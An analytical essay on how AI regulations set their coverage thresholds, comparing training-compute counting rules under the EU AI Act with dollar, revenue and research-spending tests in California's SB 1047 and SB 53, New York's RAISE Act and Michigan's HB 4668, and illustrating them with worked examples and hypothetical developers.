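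A small amount of good synthetic data can greatly improve a model's performance on a particular task. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 45 to 68 per cent. The additional training used about 2 per cent as much compute as the original training. A similar method brought a model with 125 million parameters to 63 per cent. Small models like these still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than larger ones, so the gains may not extend far beyond the test.

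Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the compute is roughly:

C = 2 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters in the model that writes the text, and D is the number of tokens it writes, including any the developer throws away. A developer that runs the model itself knows both numbers. One that buys text through an online service usually doesn't know N, and one that collects text from the web may not know which parts a model wrote.

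Developers now use models for more than generating training text. The Chinese company Moonshot used them to build practice environments for its Kimi K2 model, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Other developers use models to judge the quality of existing data, filter it, or add reasoning steps to mathematics problems. Rules written for generated text may not cover all of this work.

### Reward models and discarded runs

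For tasks whose answers a computer can't check, developers often train a separate reward model to score the main model's attempts, then use the scores to guide its training. Writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind report that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A developer may generate and score millions of answers to build and use a reward model.

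The largest companies don't publish how much compute this takes, but in one open project it took very little. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on pairs of better and worse answers graded by another model. That stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model, and raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2. The estimate leaves out the compute used to write and grade the answers, but another developer could reuse the graded answers.

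Discarded runs are a much larger omission, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final runs took only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024. Some discarded runs contribute directly to a specific model. If a developer trains five versions and releases the best, the other four helped it identify that one.

A company knows how much compute these runs used, but it still has to divide the total among its models. If one model is near a threshold, the company has an incentive to count the compute from shared experiments toward the others.

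### After training ends

A perfect count of training compute would still leave out the computation done when people use the model. A reasoning model can do better if it works on a problem for longer, and a user can also ask for many attempts and keep the best. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ operations, an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶, and a hundred such attempts take about 10¹⁸. Those hundred attempts take ten thousand times as much computation as the short answer, but a ten-millionth as much as a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

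Tools can have a similar effect. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without, although its training compute was the same. They also cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which connects its Claude model to external tools and databases. These connections make Claude a much better coding assistant without additional training.

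A developer can't report this compute in advance, because users decide how much to use and which tools to connect. Under the AI Act, the count covers only work done before deployment. Regulators can instead address use through testing, by specifying how long the model may reason and which tools it must have, but the results apply only to the settings tested. Once a model's weights are public, others can give it more compute or better tools, and the developer can't stop them.

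### Seven principles for counting

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for deciding what to include:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that a developer uses for a project, including teachers, data preparation and discarded runs.
2. Exclude the resources that went into open models and datasets that the developer obtained free from others.
3. Exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data.
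4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't practical.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which can trigger the legal duties.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

Open resources are exempt partly because the origins of free models and datasets are often impossible to trace, and partly because anyone can already use them. But a developer could exploit the exemption by publishing a half-finished model, downloading it again and counting only the rest of the training. Casper and colleagues would prevent this by counting anything the same developer released recently, for example within the six months before the project began.

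Even this broad count excludes staff, operations and hardware purchases, so it does not cover the full cost of development. A developer that buys human-written data from a supplier would apparently have to report the cost, but one that employs the writers directly could leave out their pay as an ordinary staff cost.

The exemption for safety work is the most disputed. Casper and colleagues don't want a threshold to discourage developers from testing a model or training it to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capability. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the problem and would make developers justify each exemption. Testing is easy to exempt, since it doesn't change the model. The case for exempting safety training is weaker, because refusal training probably takes too little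 compute to matter for most thresholds, and the exemption would invite arguments about what other training qualifies.

The Frontier Model Forum, a group that represents large AI companies, published narrower rules in 2024. Casper and colleagues say these rules let the calculation depend on context and count only end-to-end training. The rules they describe leave out discarded branches of development and "recomputation", in which the computer repeats a calculation because it didn't have enough memory to keep the result. Casper and colleagues object that developers could use the rules to hide substantial parts of a project.

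Their objection is persuasive for discarded branches but much less so for recomputation. Repeating a calculation to save memory adds nothing to what a model can do, so excluding it makes compute a slightly better proxy for capability. Erben and colleagues agree with the Forum on many points, including discarded branches, which they see as contributing to the field's general progress. That description fits a failed experiment fairly well, but not a choice among several nearly finished models.

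### How the EU counts

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. An explanatory passage mentions pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning but doesn't fully list what counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in many of the details. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

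The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it allows several large exceptions. The table compares how the Commission and the other two proposals treat each input.

| Input | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Training a teacher | Not counted | Not counted if the teacher no longer changes | Counted, unless it was a free open model |
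| Running the teacher | Counted under the general rule | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not counted under their own test | Counted |
| Training a reward model | Not counted | Counted only if it and the main model train each other | Counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Safety training | Counted if it changes the model | Counted | Not counted if it only reduces risk |

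Erben and colleagues exclude synthetic data because another developer could reuse it, though they accept that the Act supports including it. The Commission includes it and gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find those ten. The same reasoning seems to apply to a developer that trains ten models and releases the best one. But the Commission exempts experiments that help only through what people learn from them, and it doesn't say whether that exemption covers choosing among finished models.

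Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, since a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That is reasonable for text collected from the web, but a developer could publish its own synthetic data before training on it. The Commission has no equivalent of the six-month rule that Casper and colleagues suggest.

Different counting rules can also give very different totals when a developer combines existing models. If ten models each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission counts the compute for all of them, which gives 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest figure, 10²⁵, because the combined model is unlikely to be ten times as capable. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute.

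Developers can estimate compute from the model's design or from chip use, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. Erben and colleagues would require both methods and use the geometric mean, the square root of the two results multiplied together. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that add up to less than 20 per cent of the total. Including or excluding a teacher model changes the total much more than errors of this size.

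### When someone else modifies a model

Many companies start with another developer's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, a change counts as significant when it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, which the Commission generally identifies by training compute above 10²³ FLOP, it is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

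The rule applies only to outsiders. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further work by the original developer remains part of the same model's lifecycle. An outsider who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

The Commission set a relative limit because the same additional data takes more compute to process with a larger model. This treats small and large models equally, but it allows very large modifications in absolute terms. A company could use 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify a model that originally took 5 × 10²⁶ and stay below the one-third guideline, although training a new model with the same amount would take sixteen times the systemic-risk threshold.

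Reasoning training is a more immediate problem for this rule. The training that produced o1 probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's compute, and R1-Zero's used at most about a fifth of its base model's. If another developer had made either modification, it would have fallen below the one-third threshold, even though the improvements were among the largest on record. The Commission could still act, because the threshold is only indicative and the actual test is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission also says that few modifications currently reach the threshold and that it may revise its approach. But a company that relies on the compute figure could transform a model's abilities without expecting any new duties.

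### Separate triggers for cost and compute

Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can reduce one without reducing the other. For example, a developer could try to avoid a compute threshold by paying people to write more of its training data, or a cost threshold by generating more of it by machine.

Measuring both spending and compute also helps catch mistakes and fraud. Suppose a developer buys a trillion tokens of synthetic text from another company at $10 per million. It may not know how much compute the supplier used, but it will have an invoice for $10 million. Compute is the more dependable measure when a developer owns its chips or gets a large discount on them, since neither changes the number of operations.

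These advantages depend on what the cost figure covers. The rental cost of the final training run adds little information beyond the compute figure, so a cost trigger is useful mainly when it also includes spending on experiments, purchased data and access to other companies' models.

A law with two triggers will cover more models that are harmless, since crossing either threshold is enough. Developers also have to keep two sets of records.

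### One project, three counts

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and keeps it private. It then releases a student with 30 billion parameters, which it trained on the same number of tokens, using the teacher's probabilities for 6 trillion of them. Both models use all their parameters for every token. The student's reasoning training takes a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. The company's experiments use 1.2 operations for every operation in a final run, in line with the median that Cottier and colleagues found.

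The narrow count below covers the student's own training. The other two apply the Commission's guidelines and the principles of Casper and colleagues.

| Activity | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Narrow count | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's pre-training | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Student's reasoning training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Running the teacher | 4.8 | – | 4.8 | 4.8 |
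| Training the teacher | 36 | – | – | 36 |
| Experiments | 47 | – | – | 47 |
| Total | 91 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 91 |

Under the narrow count, the student's total is about a third of the 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Under the Commission's rules, the estimate is 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the threshold, but with a 30 per cent margin of error the true figure could be as high as 10.4 × 10²⁴. The estimate itself would cross the threshold if the company used the teacher for about 8.5 trillion tokens instead of 6 trillion. Under the broad count, the teacher's training alone puts the student well past the threshold. All three totals exceed 10²³ FLOP, so the student would at least count as a general-purpose model, which carries lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

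At October 2026 rental prices for H100 chips and 40 per cent utilisation, the three totals correspond to about $6 million, $15 million and $175 million. Only the broad count exceeds a $100 million threshold, and without the experiments its computing would cost about $85 million.

Small changes in the arrangement can change the total as much as the choice of rules does. The next table shows the total for three variations, again in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so any total above 10 crosses the EU threshold.

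| Variation | Narrow count | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 3.2 | 8.0 | 91 |
| The teacher covers all 15 trillion tokens | 3.2 | 15 | 98 |
| The student starts as a cut-down copy of the teacher | 3.2 | 44 | 91 |
| The teacher is another developer's free open model | 3.2 | 8.0 | 12 |

In the third row, the Commission's total rises more than fivefold because the Commission counts the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. The count for Nvidia's Minitron 4B would likewise include the training of the larger model that Nvidia cut down to make it. The Commission doesn't count a teacher's training when the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so a company that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to prefer distillation from outputs to reusing weights, even if both methods produce equally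 capable models.

If an outside company cut down the teacher instead, it would probably not become a provider, because its 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work is about 22 per cent of the teacher's training compute, well under a third.

The private teacher might come under the AI Act. It exceeds the threshold on its own, and the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product. It is unclear whether training a student qualifies. Casper and colleagues suggest that legislators may want to regulate developers or families of related models instead of individual models. That would resolve this when one company makes both models, but not when the teacher belongs to someone else.

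## Thresholds set in dollars of training cost, revenue or research spending

Many of the disputes over counting arise because a law has to assign compute or money to a single model. California's SB 1047, the best-known early American bill on frontier AI, set a threshold of $100 million in training cost per model. Later state laws base their dollar threshold on the developer's revenue instead, and some proposals base it on the developer's research spending.

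### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down, and assess whether they could cause mass casualties or similar harm. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 had no dollar threshold. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a model was covered if it met either of two criteria:

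- Its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- Its developer used enough computing that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

The benchmark criterion was there to deal with falling costs, since the law would cover smaller and smaller training runs as methods improved.

The May 2024 text would also have covered a cheap model that performed as well as an expensive one. In June, Wiener replaced that criterion with a cost floor. In the final text, a newly trained model was covered only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. This excluded every model below 10²⁶ operations, however capable, and the cost floor would also exclude larger ones if computing became cheap enough.

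Suppose that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost exactly $100 million in 2024, that the price of an operation fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3 each year. The table shows the smallest run each text would cover if nobody changed the 10²⁶ figure.

| | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest covered run in 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
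| Smallest covered run in 2027 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cost of that run in 2027 | $1.3 million | $100 million |

After three years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 74. A model just below the final text's threshold could be as capable as one trained with 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP using 2024 methods, about fifteen times the compute of the largest known training run.

The blogger TheZvi, who supported the bill, made this criticism in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*: "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." He expected the cost of 10²⁶ operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024, and cited a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that it was already about $70 million on newer chips.

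Prices didn't fall that steadily. Under the final text, a training run had to exceed whichever was larger:

10²⁶ FLOP, or $100 million / price per operation

At the October 2026 index price for renting an H100, $100 million buys about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit format, so the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would still determine which models were covered. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the dollar minimum would determine coverage instead. That may already be the case for developers who train in 8-bit format on newer chips.

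### What the floor was for

Wiener explained at a town hall that he wanted to cover only the very largest models and to regulate with a light touch, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Ari Kagan, who represented one of its sponsors, said the bill targeted a very small number of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. When Wiener announced the amendments, he said that they left start-ups "free to innovate without any new burdens", according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*.

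There was also a good technical reason for some kind of lower limit. Under the May text, the standard of comparison stayed fixed at 2024. On the table's assumptions, the text would have covered training runs costing $1.3 million by 2027. A university or small company could afford such a run, and the resulting model might by then be harmless. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) thought that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be dangerous, but also that in five years it might make no sense to rigorously test models trained with 10²⁶ operations, when others had used a thousand times as many.

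TheZvi argued that the earlier bill already had a better way to exempt harmless models. A developer could claim an exemption by giving reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to having one. The committee's amendments removed that exemption later in June, and the dollar floor then became the main protection for developers of models that were large but no longer remarkable.

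TheZvi also conceded that the floor might matter little in practice. He reasoned that by the time $100 million could buy a given capability, another company would probably have spent more and trained a stronger model, which the law would cover. The argument is reasonable if the purpose is to examine each new capability when it first appears, but the law would offer less protection against misuse of later models, especially ones that anyone can download.

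From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, so it could have lowered the effective threshold only to the amount of compute that $100 million buys. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, a model trained with that much compute would still have been exempt, because it would cost only about $19 million at October 2026 prices. The committee acknowledged that legislators might need to pass another law if dangerous models came to cost less than $100 million.

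The final bill adjusted its dollar threshold each year for consumer price inflation, according to AGORA's copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Consumer prices have little to do with the price of computing and usually rise, so the adjustment would have raised the threshold even in years when training became cheaper.

### Did $100 million protect start-ups?

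The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the floor "largely meaningless" in a letter to Wiener that August. It claimed that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely had training costs above $100 million, and pointed out that many had raised more than that from investors.

A start-up can spend only part of the money it raises on training one model, though, because it also has to pay for experiments, staff and failed runs. The three developers with known figures used only about 10 to 23 per cent of their research computing on final runs. At that share, a start-up with $100 million could afford a final run of perhaps $10 million to $20 million. To be covered, the run would also have to exceed 10²⁶ operations, which no released model was known to have done when the firm wrote its letter.

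The letter was more persuasive about fine-tuning. At the time, the bill also covered any company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, regardless of cost. The final text added a $10 million floor. With H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, that much fine-tuning costs less than $10 million only if rents fall below about 47 cents per chip-hour, so the floor would have changed little unless the agency lowered the compute threshold.

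Andreessen Horowitz also warned that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But their developers had trained them from scratch, and the lower threshold applied only to someone who fine-tuned a model the bill already covered.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 for nearly the opposite reason. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The floor that Wiener had added to reassure start-ups made the bill more open to this objection. The May text would have addressed it only partly, because it could have covered a small general-purpose model with strong benchmark scores but probably not a specialised tool for designing toxic molecules.

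### A standard price instead of an invoice

One of the main problems with training costs is that developers can pay different amounts for the same computing, depending on whether they own their chips or rent them at a discount. SB 1047 avoided this by valuing a model's computing at average cloud prices. TheZvi welcomed a related change that used average prices to calculate penalties, because developers could otherwise reduce their penalties through creative accounting.

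Because of that consistency, the cost figure adds little to the FLOP count. It also depends on the developer's estimate of the average market price of compute, which the bill said must be "reasonable". In October 2026, the median advertised rental price of an H100 was nearly 30 per cent higher than the average price of completed rentals. A training run that cost about $90 million at the lower price would cross the threshold at the higher one.

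### New York and Michigan

New York's legislature reused the $100 million figure when it passed the RAISE Act in 2025. The original text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Like the final SB 1047, it required a model to meet both tests. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

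That clause restored some of the coverage California had lost when it dropped the performance criterion. Under the original RAISE Act, a $6 million student model could count as a frontier model if its teacher did, even though its own training was far below both main thresholds. The clause didn't cover a cheap model that became equally capable in some other way.

Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and adopted California's newer wording, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The main public reason was consistency between states. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, with the amendments already agreed, she said it built on California's law and would create a common benchmark for the leading technology states. Consistency is a reason for states to share a definition, but it doesn't show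 that the new definition is a better proxy for risk.

The amendments widened the law's scope in one way and narrowed it in another. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP now counts even if its computing costs less than $100 million, a change that matters more as computing prices fall. But a distilled model now generally counts only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, and very few distilled models will reach that level.

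Michigan's HB 4668, a bill introduced in 2025, applies the same $100 million threshold to the developer. It covers companies that spend at least that much on computing for their models over 12 months, including at least $5 million on a single model. Because the bill adds up spending across models, a company can't avoid it by dividing its work among several medium-sized ones. The bill would still miss some important developers. DeepSeek's $5.6 million final run for V3 would meet the $5 million minimum, but rough estimates of all the computing behind V3 range from $7 million to $58 million, below the $100 million threshold. Michigan's approach remains a proposal, as Maldonado lists only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws enacted or in force.

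### Revenue above $500 million

After the veto, Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has no training-cost test. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

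An earlier version set the revenue figure at $100 million. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the increase among several changes that legislators made to address opposition. It says the two tiers put the stricter duties on developers with more resources while keeping basic rules for the rest.

| Duty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
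| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Report to the state on risks from internal use | No | Yes |

This softens the effect of requiring both tests to be met. SB 1047 entirely exempted models that cost less than $100 million, whereas SB 53 still requires a small company that trains with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents and publish basic information. Maldonado reports that Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, match California's definition.

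Revenue is a good measure of whether a company can afford lawyers, testing staff and paperwork. It is fairly easy to check because companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes. Few companies would give up sales to avoid publishing a safety plan. A company could try to avoid the threshold by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales, but counting affiliates' revenue prevents the simplest version of this.

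Revenue is a much weaker measure of what a model can do, partly because it usually arrives after the capability that produces it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, a year in which press reports put its revenue at about $28 million, and released the model in March 2023. Under SB 53's revenue test, which uses the previous year's figure, OpenAI could not have become a large developer until January 2024. GPT-4 used too little training compute to meet the law's other test, but the same delay could affect a new company with a larger model.

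Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million lengthens the delay. A company whose revenue triples every year takes about 18 months to grow from one to the other. Its new duties may then not begin for almost another year, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

The delay causes the most trouble when developers use models internally. A developer can use a powerful model in its own research for months before selling it, and a loss of control or a theft might first occur during that time. SB 53 requires reports about these risks only from large developers, so a well-funded company with no product yet doesn't have to submit them, even if its model is among the world's most capable.

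### The California Report's warning

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published three months before SB 53 passed, described four kinds of threshold, based on: properties of the developer, such as its revenue or number of employees; the money or compute used to develop the model; the model's test results; and the model's impact, such as its number of users. The report called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in the current industry.

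Dollar thresholds can miss small companies such as DeepSeek, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by conventional measures such as number of employees. They can also catch very large companies in other industries, such as carmakers, that are only experimenting with AI, because total revenue doesn't measure a company's AI work.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups quoted this passage against SB 53. They argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and that small developers could build models as risky as those of large ones. Their letter said the bill covered models above 10²⁶ operations only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, but it omitted the basic duties that apply to smaller frontier developers.

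Their general point is right, but DeepSeek is a poor example of a gap in the revenue test. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one-thirtieth of SB 53's compute threshold, so the law would not cover it whatever DeepSeek's revenue. The revenue test matters only for companies that have already exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. At October 2026 prices, a run of that size in 16-bit format costs about $190 million, so those below the revenue threshold will mostly be start-ups with rich investors or companies whose other businesses are fairly small.

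The compute test also addresses the report's concern about other industries. A carmaker with $100 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 until it begins training a frontier model. The report objected specifically to customary measures that ignore the nature of the AI industry, and SB 53 doesn't use revenue alone.

The report also recommended matching each threshold to the purpose of the rule. If legislators want to encourage start-ups, it said, an exemption based on revenue or staff numbers may be appropriate. That supports using revenue to decide who must bear expensive duties, but not which models are dangerous. Anthropic defended SB 53's exemption on both grounds, saying that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't face unnecessary burdens. The point about burdens is easy to accept, but whether smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful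 models depends on how well-funded they are.

The report also advised legislators against relying on training costs alone. It preferred compute as a cost measure, but recommended using even that only as an initial filter. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may consider the estimated cost of training, among other facts, when it designates a model.

### Spending on AI research

Anthropic has proposed a test that depends less on sales, because a developer with no customers can still be covered if it spends enough. In 2025 it suggested covering companies with roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Its 2026 proposal uses $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Counting only AI revenue addresses the California Report's concern about companies in other industries.

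Using total research spending also avoids having to divide shared costs among models. The method of division could change the reported computing cost of GPT-4.5 more than fourfold. The total includes spending on private teacher models, discarded runs and purchased data, which a narrow count of one model's compute can miss.

The $1 billion threshold roughly matches a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If a company spent the whole amount on computing, and put 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of it into final training runs, as OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax did, those runs would cost about $96 million to $226 million. At the October H100 price and 40 per cent utilisation, that would buy about 0.5 to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, divided among all the models the company released that year. Any money spent on salaries would reduce this total. A company that put an unusually large share into one run could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP while spending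 well under $1 billion.

Research spending is harder to define than revenue. Companies listed in the United States report their total research and development costs, but the accounts of Google or Amazon don't show how much of that spending would count as AI research under a new law. Companies and regulators could disagree about whether to include chip design, robotics and recommendation systems. Even a company that works only on AI has to separate the cost of research from the cost of serving customers, which is difficult if it runs both on one pool of computing, as Anthropic does.

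AI revenue can also be hard to separate from other revenue. A company that sells access to a model can report those sales easily, but one that adds AI to an office program or a search engine has to decide how much of the existing price or advertising income to count. A law would need rules for dividing this revenue, and large companies with mixed businesses would have more room to argue about the amount than specialised ones.

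### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should focus on the few large companies that develop the most advanced AI. They suggest annual spending on AI research and development as one way to identify these companies.

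Part of their argument is that many of the risks depend on how a company operates. Its security determines whether someone can steal a model, and its internal rules determine what its staff can do with one before release. A product may also combine several models, or become more capable through better tools and longer reasoning, without a new training run that crosses a threshold. A law that applies to the company can cover all of this, which regulating one model at a time may not.

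GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so a compute threshold set between the two would have missed the newer model. A threshold of $1 billion in company research spending, by contrast, would have covered OpenAI throughout.

Banking law offers a precedent, which the California Report mentions in its discussion of thresholds. American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, because the failure of such a bank could damage the wider economy. The regulator examines the whole bank without waiting for any one loan to exceed a limit. But bank assets measure that danger more directly than research spending measures AI risk. Other people can lose more money when a bank has a larger balance sheet, whereas a company can spend $1 billion on AI research that leads nowhere.

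Under company-based regulation, a developer with dozens of models can't give each one months of testing, so lawmakers or the regulator still have to decide which ones need it. Once a dollar threshold has determined which companies the law covers, compute or early test results could be used to choose which of their models to examine.

More seriously, the research test can miss capable followers. Z.ai, whose open model GLM-5.3 could produce working cyberattacks cheaply in 2026, spent less than $250 million on outside computing for research in the year to mid-2025. Its spending has probably grown since then, and that figure excludes some of its costs, so it may now be near or above the threshold. But a company spending what Z.ai spent then would fall below the research threshold, and a similar company in 2027 could presumably do more with the same money.

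Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best for capabilities that appear first at the largest companies, which have the biggest research budgets. Legislators who also want to cover cheap models with dangerous capabilities would need another rule.

### How the tests treat four developers

Four hypothetical companies show where the tests differ. All figures are for 2027, and the first three companies' models perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024.

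- **Efficient start-up:** It trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for about $8 million. It has $20 million in revenue and spends $50 million on research.
- **Well-funded start-up:** It trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for about $290 million. It has $50 million in revenue and spends $900 million on research.
- **AI company:** Its largest run takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and costs about $115 million. It has $8 billion in AI revenue and spends $5 billion on research.
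- **Carmaker:** It trains a small model for its own use. It has $100 billion in revenue, none of it from AI, and spends $300 million on AI research.

| Test | Efficient start-up | Well-funded start-up | AI company | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047, final text with 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
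| SB 53 | Not covered | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Total revenue above $500 million, used alone | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

None of the dollar tests covers the efficient start-up, because its spending and sales are small. Only the May 2024 text covers it, because that text uses a performance test. The same test would also cover a harmless model with the same scores, and the developer would have to predict those scores before training.

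The AI company falls outside both the final SB 1047 and SB 53 because it spreads its money over many experiments and moderately sized runs. The well-funded start-up falls outside the company tests because it has no revenue yet and its research spending is just below the limit. A law could cover both by applying its basic duties to any developer that meets either SB 53's compute test or the AI revenue and research test. This would widen the law without returning to a performance criterion, but more companies would have to keep records of both compute and spending.

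### How the dollar figures age

Falling costs weaken a fixed threshold for training cost. A fixed threshold for company revenue or research spending instead covers more companies each year, because the industry's sales and research budgets are growing. Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal work grew about fivefold in a year. If another company's spending grew that fast from $200 million, it would reach about $1 billion in 12 months.

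Some of those companies will have become serious frontier developers, and the law should probably cover them. Others may be paying more for the same chips. H100 rents rose during 2026, so a company that rented the same number of H100s for research throughout could have gone from spending about $750 million a year to more than $1 billion. A competitor with a long-term contract would have avoided that increase and stayed below the threshold while using the same amount of computing.

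## Thresholds set in compute or in measured capability

Training compute and test results describe the model itself, which is what most of these laws are meant to control, whereas revenue and research spending describe its developer. Compute figures are available earlier, but test results are more closely related to how dangerous the model is.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler compare training compute with ten other measures regulators could use. The table gives their ratings for five of the eleven, including effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods).

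| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

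Several measures track risk better than compute does, but compute works best as a first filter because none of its ratings are low and developers know it before training. The ratings are preliminary judgements from 2024, before reasoning training became important.

Compute is also easier for outsiders to check than capability. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model, its data or its code. Checking a capability score may require access to the model, and publishing the score could show rivals how much a developer's methods have improved.

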